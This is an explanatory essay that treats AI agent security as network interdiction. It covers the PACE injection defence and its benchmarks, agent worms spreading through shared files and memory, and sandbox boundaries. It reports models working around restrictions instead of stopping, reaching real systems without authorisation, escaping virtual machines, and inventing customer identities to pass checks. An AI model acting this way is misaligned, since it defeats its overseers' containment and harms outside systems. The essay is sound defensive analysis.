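$$\kappa(e) = \begin{cases} \text{cost of the cheapest intervention that severs } e, & \text{if } e \text{ belongs to the proposed call} \\ \infty, & \text{if } e \text{ belongs to an earlier call} \end{cases}$$

The arcs from earlier calls have infinite capacity because nobody can undo a call that has already run. An arc of the proposed call also has infinite capacity if no intervention can cut it.

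### Two candidates for the minimum

A general minimum cut may have to weigh up many combinations of arcs. Here, every path to the target ends in the same way, with an argument, the proposed call and its effect. Let $e_T$ be the arc from the call to its effect, and $A^*$ the arcs of all arguments that a source can reach. To close every path, PACE has to cut either $e_T$ or every arc in $A^*$. Any additional arc would only add to the cost, so the minimum is

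$$\min\Big\{\kappa(e_T), \; \sum_{e \in A^*} \kappa(e)\Big\}$$

The first option blocks the call, and the second removes its dangerous arguments. If blocking send_mail has a weight of 3 and removing an argument has a weight of 2, the lower-weight choice for Dana's message is to remove the text. If the address had also come from an untrusted source, removing both arguments would have a total weight of 4, and PACE would block the call instead. Given the sources and weights, PACE only has to find which arguments the sources can reach. This takes one pass through the graph, in time proportional to the graph's size.

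In practice, the second option, replacing the argument, is almost never available. PACE may treat an argument's arc as cut only if the replacement is guaranteed to reveal nothing about the original, not even its length, and the agent's decision to make the call is guaranteed not to depend on that argument. The second guarantee is hard to provide when a language model chooses the calls, because an injected instruction may be the reason for the call. Without that guarantee, the arc has infinite capacity, and the minimum cut is to block the call.

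The test records confirm this. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended agent tasks, 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls had a non-empty cut, but PACE never carried out a rewrite that let a call go ahead. The minimum-cut calculation was therefore equivalent to checking whether any path existed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the cut is useful only where removing arguments is possible and is the lower-weight option. They keep the general formulation because it would still work if a later version added intermediate steps to the proposed call.

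### Checking the effect against the request

A path from untrusted text to an outgoing email doesn't prove that anything is wrong. The user asked the assistant to forward Dana's message, which requires sending text from that message. PACE therefore needs a second check to determine what the user allowed.

PACE translates the request into permissions with limits on purpose, resources, arguments, number of uses and duration. It bases these permissions only on the trusted request, company policy and the tools' formal descriptions, so an injected instruction can't widen them. It then breaks the proposed call into its individual effects and tests each against nine conditions, including whether a permission covers the effect, whether confidential data stays where it should and whether the effect would outlast the session.

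Checking only where data came from can fail badly. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested 40 attacks in which a trusted document contained a passage from an outside source. A defence that used only this check let all 40 through, because it treated everything in a trusted document as trusted.

Judging a whole call by the origin of its data is also too coarse. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) compares two emails whose text comes from an outside source. The user chose the recipient of the first email, but the outside source chose the recipient of the second. A rule based only on whether the call contains outside data must either block both emails or allow both.

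The request can also determine where each argument may come from. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, give the example of an agent booking a flight. The flight code must come from the flight search, so their defence rejects a code that an attacker planted in a hotel listing, even though the user asked for a booking. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the defence lowered attack success from 40% to 1%, and the agent still completed 76% of the tasks.

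### The certified version and the tested version

Li and colleagues describe two versions of PACE. In the certified version, a call runs only if it passes the effect check and PACE has made the cut. If PACE changes an argument, it also checks the effects of the changed call. A separate program confirms that the cut closes every path in the graph, but not that it is a minimum cut.

The PACE paper proves that in this version, protected data can't reach an unsafe effect along a recorded path. If every call in the run goes through PACE, this holds for the whole run, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading a plan over many harmless-looking calls. The proof assumes that the graph contains every link of the path, that the labels for sources and unsafe effects are complete, and that each intervention cuts what it is supposed to cut. The data must also stay unchanged between the check and the call.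 Otherwise, a second call could write a password into a file after PACE had approved sending that file.

The tested version of PACE can restore a call that the cut blocks if the effect check accepts it. In the example, it could forward Dana's message because the user asked it to, but the path from the message to the outgoing mail would stay open. The tested version can also release some low-impact calls that lack authorisation and make predefined repairs without rechecking the final effects. All the published results come from this version, so they don't measure the version the proof applies to.

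### Results on eight benchmarks

The tests used eight benchmarks and three models: gpt-5.6-luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-27B. Each of the 79 comparisons covered one group of attacks on one model. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62, tied for the lowest in 14 and did worse than another defence in three. In those three, the defence that blocked more attacks left the agent less useful. For example, on one group of attacks in a web benchmark, FIDES, which tracks data with security labels, let 2.4% through and PACE let 4.8% through, but the agent completed no tasks with FIDES and 92.9% with PACE.

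The table shows two of the benchmarks, with the most successful group of attacks in each case.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without and with PACE | Tasks completed without and with PACE |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen | 48.0%, 0% | 62.6%, 59.7% |
| AgentDojo, DeepSeek | 99.8%, 5.1% | 75.7%, 75.3% |
| AgentDojo, gpt-5.6-luna | 100%, 8.1% | 73.8%, 72.1% |
| AgentDyn, Qwen | 32.5%, 0% | 63.4%, 60.5% |
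| AgentDyn, DeepSeek | 19.5%, 0.1% | 65.0%, 63.6% |
| AgentDyn, gpt-5.6-luna | 19.5%, 0% | 74.8%, 73.6% |

On the full benchmarks, PACE never lowered usefulness by more than three percentage points. APPA's loss was much larger, but it was measured on different tests.

The 79 columns omit one measure that matters for leaks. InjecAgent, another of the benchmarks, splits data theft into two stages and measures the second only when the first has succeeded. With gpt-5.6-luna, the second stage succeeded 30.8% of the time under PACE, compared with 50.5% without a defence. Few attacks reached the second stage, and less than 1% of data-theft attempts succeeded overall.

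### Which part does the work

To separate the effects of three PACE components, Li and colleagues ran 1,167 cases with Qwen under every combination of them. The components are the cut, the effect check, and an adjustment to how PACE handles calls at the point of execution, meant mainly to prevent needless refusals. PASB, in the last column, tests attacks on a personal assistant, including attacks through its memory.

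| Components | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed | PASB: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% | 41.4% |
| cut only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% | 31.0% |
| effect check only | 0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 0% |
| effect check and adjustment | 0% | 66.2% | 0% | 31.7% | 0% |
| all three | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 33.3% | 0% |

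Most of the security came from the effect check. Adding the cut to the other two components lowered the attack success rate only on WASP, the web benchmark, where it fell from 8.3% and 16.7% in the two groups of attacks to zero in both. WASP contributed only 24 cases, and the adjustment component also reached zero there without the cut. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the tested version needs a minimum cut.

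The cut alone blocked nearly all useful work on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. PACE treats everything a tool returns as untrusted, so even looking up an account number and then paying into that account creates a forbidden path. The certified version must keep these blocks, so it would probably lose about as much usefulness as the cut alone.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a broader form of the problem, called label creep. If everything an agent derives from sensitive data also counts as sensitive, the label spreads through the run and affects more and more calls. They simulated thousands of tasks, each divided among several agents. The label spread less when the agents were connected directly, and when a few of them held all the sensitive tools. Even the best arrangement couldn't prevent label creep, so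 they conclude that such systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

Even with all three components, usefulness on AgentDyn fell from 66.7% to 33.3% in this experiment. The 60 AgentDyn cases had a different mix of tasks from the full benchmark, where Qwen lost less than three points. An operator therefore can't assume that the small average loss will apply to their own agent's tasks.

### An attacker who adapts

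The benchmark attacks use fixed texts, but a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. Li and colleagues ran a small test of this on 30 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo. A language model rewrote the injected text in response to PACE's decisions, for up to 50 attempts per pair. The attacker succeeded on 21 pairs without a defence and on none with PACE, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 11.4% against PACE.

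The agent proposed the exact harmful call 157 times, and PACE blocked it each time because the user hadn't authorised it. These calls came from 14 combinations. The agent never proposed the exact call in the other 16, so the test shows less about how PACE would have handled it there.

All 30 goals also lay outside what the user's request allowed, which favours PACE. The same is true of only 375 of the benchmark's 629 combinations. In the other 254, the attacker's calls pass the authorisation test, and the adaptive attacker tried none of these.

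Defences that first reported almost no successful attacks have often failed later. Matsuoka cites a study of twelve defences, many of which had reported such results, in which adaptive attacks defeated most of them more than 90% of the time. PACE's permissions are harder to manipulate than a language model's judgement, but testing 30 combinations with one model isn't enough to show that PACE would do better than those defences.

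### Cutting at each call or in advance

PACE appeals to operators mainly because nobody has to list the harmful plans beforehand. The graph grows during the run and contains the actual recipient and text, so PACE can help where revocation fails, when a required task and a harmful plan use the same tools. It can let the assistant forward Dana's message to the accountant but stop it from sending the message to an attacker. The effect check makes this distinction, since the cut alone would block both emails.

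This reliance on the request has a drawback if the user is the threat. A user who asks the assistant to publish a confidential file has authorised that effect, so only company policy can stop it. Revoking web_post would prevent the publication no matter who asked for it.

PACE also accounts only for the flows it records. It recognises a protected text in several standard encodings, but not if the model paraphrases, translates or splits it. A tool may also have effects that the graph doesn't show. *AGATE* (2026), another defence that traces where data came from, reports an effect that occurred about 25 seconds after a tool had finished, with no matching entry in its records. A missing link is less serious when it leads through a revoked tool, because the agent can't call that tool.

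Waiting until the last step to make a cut may also leave the operator with fewer options. An operator who cuts in advance can block any step of a plan. For example, if the only threat is an injection by mail, the operator can revoke search_mail for a loss of 3, but this no longer helps once the assistant has read the message. PACE minimises the loss for the current call, and the total over a long run may be much higher than the loss from one good decision at the start.

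Blocking a bad action doesn't ensure that the agent finds a good one. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah and Sah, 2026) tested two small models on customer service tasks. Its safeguard stopped up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks without breaking a rule. They often invented a customer's identity to get past a required check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cautions that this finding needs independent replication.

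Some systems intervene earlier in the run. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) estimates from past runs how likely an agent is to reach an unsafe state. In tests with household agents, prompting the agent to reconsider when the estimated risk was high reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and preserved 80% of the completed tasks. Forecasting leaves more time to act, but it can't guarantee that every harmful plan fails.

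*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) instead places the cut for each kind of stored text where it disrupts work least. It protects important settings from being overwritten. It lets the agent write ordinary files but may stop it from reading them later. For outside messages that the agent has to read, it restricts what the agent may do afterwards.

The office could combine the two approaches by revoking web_post in advance and checking every call to send_mail. In the version where send_mail can also send files, every remaining harmful plan ends with send_mail. The office would lose 2 units of usefulness instead of 6, plus the value of any legitimate mail that the check blocks. Protection against a leak by mail would depend on the check.

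## Routes that were not in the graph

Revoking tools in advance and checking each call both rely on a graph, which the operator draws beforehand or software records during the run. The main objection to using interdiction on AI agents is that no such graph can be complete. A railway has a fixed number of lines, but an agent can find routes missing from the graph by using a tool in ways nobody considered, writing new programs, finding openings on the web or getting other agents to act for it.

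Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives real examples. Claude, the company's AI model, ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic rated the real-world impact as minimal and briefed the White House and every agency involved.

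An opponent in an interdiction model behaves this way, looking for the best remaining route after each removal. But the model also assumes that the operator knows which routes remain, which was not true here. That assumption can fail for several reasons, some easier to fix than others.

### Tools with open-ended uses

A cut relies on the operator knowing what each tool can do. A command shell can do so many things that the operator can't know them all, so every revocation set has to include it. Tools that look much narrower can also do things the operator doesn't know about.

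Suppose the office gives its assistant a browser for looking things up, which saves the staff 5 units of work. On the operator's graph, the browser only brings text in. But a browser can also send text to websites, through forms and the addresses it requests, so the agent can open a confidential file and send its contents out.

In the version where send_mail can also send files, the operator's program would still recommend revoking web_post and send_mail at a cost of 6, but the leak would remain possible. If the operator adds the missing arcs, closing all three exits costs 11, while revoking read_file and search_mail costs 7. The best choice is then to keep the browser and remove the agent's access to the confidential text.

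To avoid missing routes, the operator can give each tool every arc that its connection allows, including those its description omits. A tool that can contact any web server then counts as an exit for any text the agent holds. The operator may revoke more than necessary as a result, as with a scanner's false links.

### Programs and tools made during the run

A cut also depends on the arcs staying the same while the agent works. An operator can block each new tool until they have rerun the calculation with that tool included. Programs are harder to control, because an agent that can run code can write a new program whenever it needs one.

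Blocking individual programs achieves little if the agent can rewrite them in seconds. Kosmas, Sharkey and colleagues (2023) studied a similar problem in *Interdicting Restructuring Networks with Applications in Illicit Trafficking*. In their model, the opponent can add new arcs after the defender removes some, as a drug trafficking organisation does when it replaces arrested members. They showed that arresting low-level members doesn't affect the organisation's operations if they are easy to replace.

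For an agent, the equivalent rule is that a revocation set should contain only things the agent can't rebuild. The operator can express this by giving every rebuildable arc infinite weight, so that the minimum cut avoids it. A script that copies files to a server would have infinite weight, while the machine's network connection and the agent's permission to read the files would keep their ordinary weights.

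This works because a program can do only what its environment allows. If the agent's code runs on a machine without a network connection, the operator needs to know only what the machine allows, not which programs the agent will write. The list of what the machine allows is shorter than a list of possible programs and changes less often.

### Openings in the outside world

Some routes exist only because of other people's software. Twin Cities News Talk's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) mentions a university server and a police form among the sites in the Anthropic cases. A scan of Claude's tools could have shown that Claude could contact websites, but not that a particular server had a flaw. The assumption that someone has listed every arc fails here, and the operator cannot inspect the systems where the missing arcs lie.

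Security researchers have asked when a list of attacks is complete. Dax and Künnemann (2021), in *On the Soundness of Infrastructure Adversaries*, point out that attack graphs and planning models describe an attacker by a finite set of rules, and that usually nobody proves that these rules cover every attack. They propose a test based on a more detailed model of how the network's protocols work. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of everything that can happen in the detailed model, and $\mathcal{T}^{\Pi}$ the set of everything that the planning model $\Pi$ allows, then the planning model is sound when

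$$\forall t \in \mathcal{T} \;\; \exists p \in \mathcal{T}^{\Pi}: \; p \approx t$$

The symbol $\approx$ means that both sequences contain the same shared events, such as an attacker taking over a mail server, in the same order. A sound model includes every attack that the detailed model allows, but it may also include attacks that can't happen.

Dax and Künnemann reduce soundness to four conditions. Two of them concern only the planning model, a third holds for most formal languages that describe protocols, and existing verification programs can check the fourth. They applied the method to a published model of attacks on internet email and found two flaws. After fixing these, they could show that the model was sound. The result holds for any network layout, but only for a fixed set of protocols, which they assume work as intended.

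They also define the converse property, completeness, which means that every attack in the planning model is possible in the detailed one. An incomplete model overstates the danger and can lead a defender to choose the wrong countermeasures. An operator needs soundness to be sure that a cut blocks every route, and completeness to avoid revoking more than necessary. Completeness is harder to establish because it requires proving that an attack can succeed, which means showing that something eventually happens. Practically all the relevant verification programs can check only that something bad never happens.

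An agent's operator could aim for soundness without predicting what the language model will do, by building a graph in which the model can call any tool, in any order, with any input. The operator then only has to describe the tools' effects correctly. That is realistic for a tool such as save_attachment if it runs on the company's own systems, but not for a tool that can contact any website, because its effects depend on servers that strangers run and can change at any time.

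Where a proof isn't feasible, the operator can learn from failures. Borrero, Prokopyev and Sauré (2016), in *Sequential Shortest Path Interdiction with Incomplete Information*, study a defender who knows only part of the network and an opponent who knows all of it. In each round, the defender blocks a limited number of arcs, the opponent takes the shortest remaining path, and the defender sees that path. They prove that a defender who follows the simple policy of always blocking the most damaging set of arcs in the known part of the network eventually does as well as one who knew the whole network from the start.

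The same idea works for an operator who tries to block every path, as long as the number of missing arcs is finite. Whenever the agent gets through a cut that should have stopped it, its path must have used at least one arc missing from the graph. The operator adds this arc and computes a new cut. If the graph was missing ten arcs, there can be at most ten failures. The open web has no such limit because new arcs keep appearing.

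Authorities may be able to tolerate a smuggling route working once if they learn about it that way, but a single leak by an AI agent may already be the harm that the operator wanted to prevent. The operator should therefore look for unknown routes in a test environment where a successful route does no damage. Anthropic's evaluations didn't fully meet this condition, because the models could reach real websites.

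### Other agents and stored memory

Revoking a tool from one agent doesn't remove it from other agents in the company. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* describes a test in which an agent that could only use files and messages passed an attacker's text to an agent with a command shell and network access. The second agent then carried out the attacker's instructions. The cut fails here because the graph includes only one agent's tools, and the opponent can also use another agent's.

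Suppose the office has revoked web_post and send_mail from its assistant, while a separate marketing agent publishes whatever it finds in a shared folder. The assistant can still find a confidential message with search_mail and store its attachment in that folder with save_attachment. To include this route, the graph must cover both agents, with an arc for every folder or message channel they share. If the office can't change the marketing agent, the cost of blocking every plan rises from 6 to 7. One way to block them all at that cost is to revoke save_attachment as well.

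Stored text makes this harder because a plan can continue across sessions, as with instructions in attachments that the assistant saved months ago. The dangerous pattern in the worm paper has three steps:

$$\text{write attacker's text} \;\prec\; \text{read it again} \;\prec\; \text{take a risky action}$$

The symbol $\prec$ means "happens before". The paper tested this pattern on three open-source agent frameworks. One message from an attacker reached three agents in a row, including across different frameworks, with no human action after that message. The tests used GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old, and newer models may resist such attacks better.

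In one of the frameworks, the researchers also tried removing permissions:

| Permissions | Attacker's text stays in storage | Attacker's text spreads to other agents |
|---|---|---|
| all | yes | yes |
| no messaging | yes | no |
| no file writing | no | yes |
| minimal | no | no |

Only the minimal permissions stopped both kinds of harm, and they also prevented the agent from doing its legitimate work.

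The paper describes the ideal defence as a hitting set problem, but rejects this as a practical method because the problem is NP-hard and because there may be infinitely many dangerous chains, which nobody can list in full when designing the system.

The difficulty is that new files, memory entries and messages keep appearing, so the operator can't list the steps that a future chain might use. An infinite number of chains isn't a problem by itself. The office assistant already has infinitely many harmful plans, because it can call search_mail any number of times before it forwards a message, but revoking two tools blocks them all.

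The paper's answer is to sort all text into a few classes and give each class a fixed cut point:

| Text | Where the cut lies | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| settings that define the agent's identity or rules | writing | read the settings |
| ordinary files that may contain an attacker's text | reading by the language model while it has risky tools | write files and check them with local programs |
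| long-term memory | moving an entry from a holding area into trusted memory | propose new entries |
| messages and web pages from outside | risky actions after reading | read, summarise and classify the text |

Software outside the language model admits an entry to trusted memory only if the entry has a permitted format, source and scope, a low level of authority, and an expiry date. New files or messages need no new calculation, because each falls into a class that already has a cut point.

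The paper proves that no attacker's text can complete the three steps under these rules. If the text has passed through a stored file, the software blocks the agent from reading it again, which is the second step. If the text comes directly from outside, the agent can read it, but the software blocks the risky actions that would follow. The proof does not need a list of chains, but it requires that the software intercept every such read and every risky action, that labels stay with a file permanently, that the starting state be trusted, and that the language model never be able to clear a label itself.

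The drawback is the label creep that Gregory and colleagues describe. Once the office assistant has read any message from outside, it can't send mail until someone approves the action or a separate check clears the text, so the user who wants to forward Dana's message would have to wait. The defence blocked every attack that the researchers had demonstrated in one framework. They report that legitimate work continued, but give no completion rates.

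### Closing the passage that all routes share

Anthropic responded to its October cases by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations. According to Twin Cities News Talk, the suspension will last until the company's monitoring can effectively detect such behaviour.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) lists the company's reasons as current limits in alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure.

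One can interpret both decisions as broad cuts at a single shared passage, the internet connection, which every action on a real website has to use. The companies explain the decisions in terms of monitoring and security, not minimum cuts. Closing the connection doesn't require a list of the routes a model might find. Blocking one website or one kind of request at a time would have required one, and the incidents had shown that the existing restrictions missed some routes.

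This is also the best reply to the objection that an agent's graph is never complete. The proof that a cut works uses only the arcs that lead out of $S$, the group of states on the agent's side. Suppose the real graph contains a set $N$ of arcs that nobody listed. If the operator has closed every listed arc out of $S$, the cut still blocks every path to the target as long as

$$N \cap \big(S \times (V \setminus S)\big) = \varnothing$$

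No unlisted arc may lead from the agent's side to the other side. The operator needs a complete list only of the places where something can cross, no matter how many programs the agent writes on its own side or how many openings the web has on the other.

The minimum cut isn't always the best one by this standard. In a graph with $n$ states, an unlisted arc could cross the cut between any of $|S|(n - |S|)$ pairs. In the original office example, the minimum cut of 5 leaves two states on each side, which gives four such pairs. Closing both exits is a cut of 6 but leaves only three pairs, because the leak is then the only state on the far side. In a graph with 42 states, a cut through the middle has 441 such pairs, while a cut next to the target has 41. The pairs aren't equally likely to hide a real route, but an operator who distrusts the graph might still choose a cut above the minimum, close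 to the start or the target, to leave fewer of them.

### How well enforced boundaries hold

The reply works only if the boundary exists. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's most powerful models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A graph of the intended environment would have omitted an arc that the actual system still had.

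The record is better where a boundary was in force. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated review of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In the evaluations run inside the company's sandbox software, the review found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. It also found that models had used configuration mistakes, though none of these led to a compromise of outside systems. The automated monitors may have missed cases, but the findings suggest that an operator should check the configuration at least as carefully as the sandbox itself.

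OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports a harder test, in which the company used its strongest models to attack the boundary. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. So even a boundary can have arcs that nobody listed. Still, searching for gaps in one boundary is a much smaller task than listing everything an agent could do on the web, and the company can repeat the search whenever the models improve. This is the learning by rounds that Borrero and colleagues describe, with the company's own models as the opponent.

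Both companies also prepare for the boundary to fail. Anthropic has added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI can stop the output of a training job's model within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An agent may need only seconds for a tool call, so it can take several actions in that time. An emergency stop therefore limits the damage after a cut fails, but it isn't a substitute for cutting the route.

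### What a boundary costs

A boundary blocks useful traffic along with harmful traffic. If the office disconnects its assistant from everything outside the company, the assistant loses web_post, the browser and the external part of send_mail, a total of 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, but internal mail still works. The office could instead draw the boundary around the confidential text by revoking read_file and search_mail, a total of 7. The assistant would then have nothing confidential to leak, even through an exit that nobody had listed. This second boundary fails if confidential text reaches the assistant another way, such as a user pasting it into a request. The office should choose based on whether it can more confidently list all the exits or all the ways in. That matters more than a difference of 1 unit.

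Disconnecting an agent from the internet also doesn't prevent harm inside its own environment. The agent can still delete the files it works on or pass instructions to other agents there. Preventing this requires more boundaries within the environment, and those can fail too, as they did when OpenAI's models found a way to communicate between isolated tasks.

Finally, some traffic has to cross the boundary. Researchers read evaluation results and use the code a model writes, and a finished model eventually leaves the training environment. OpenAI notes that its research settings differ from those in which customers use its released models, and for the later stages it relies on alignment tests, monitoring and safeguards against misuse. An agent that answers customers' mail or books their travel can't do its job offline, so its operator has to leave some routes open and control what goes through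 them.
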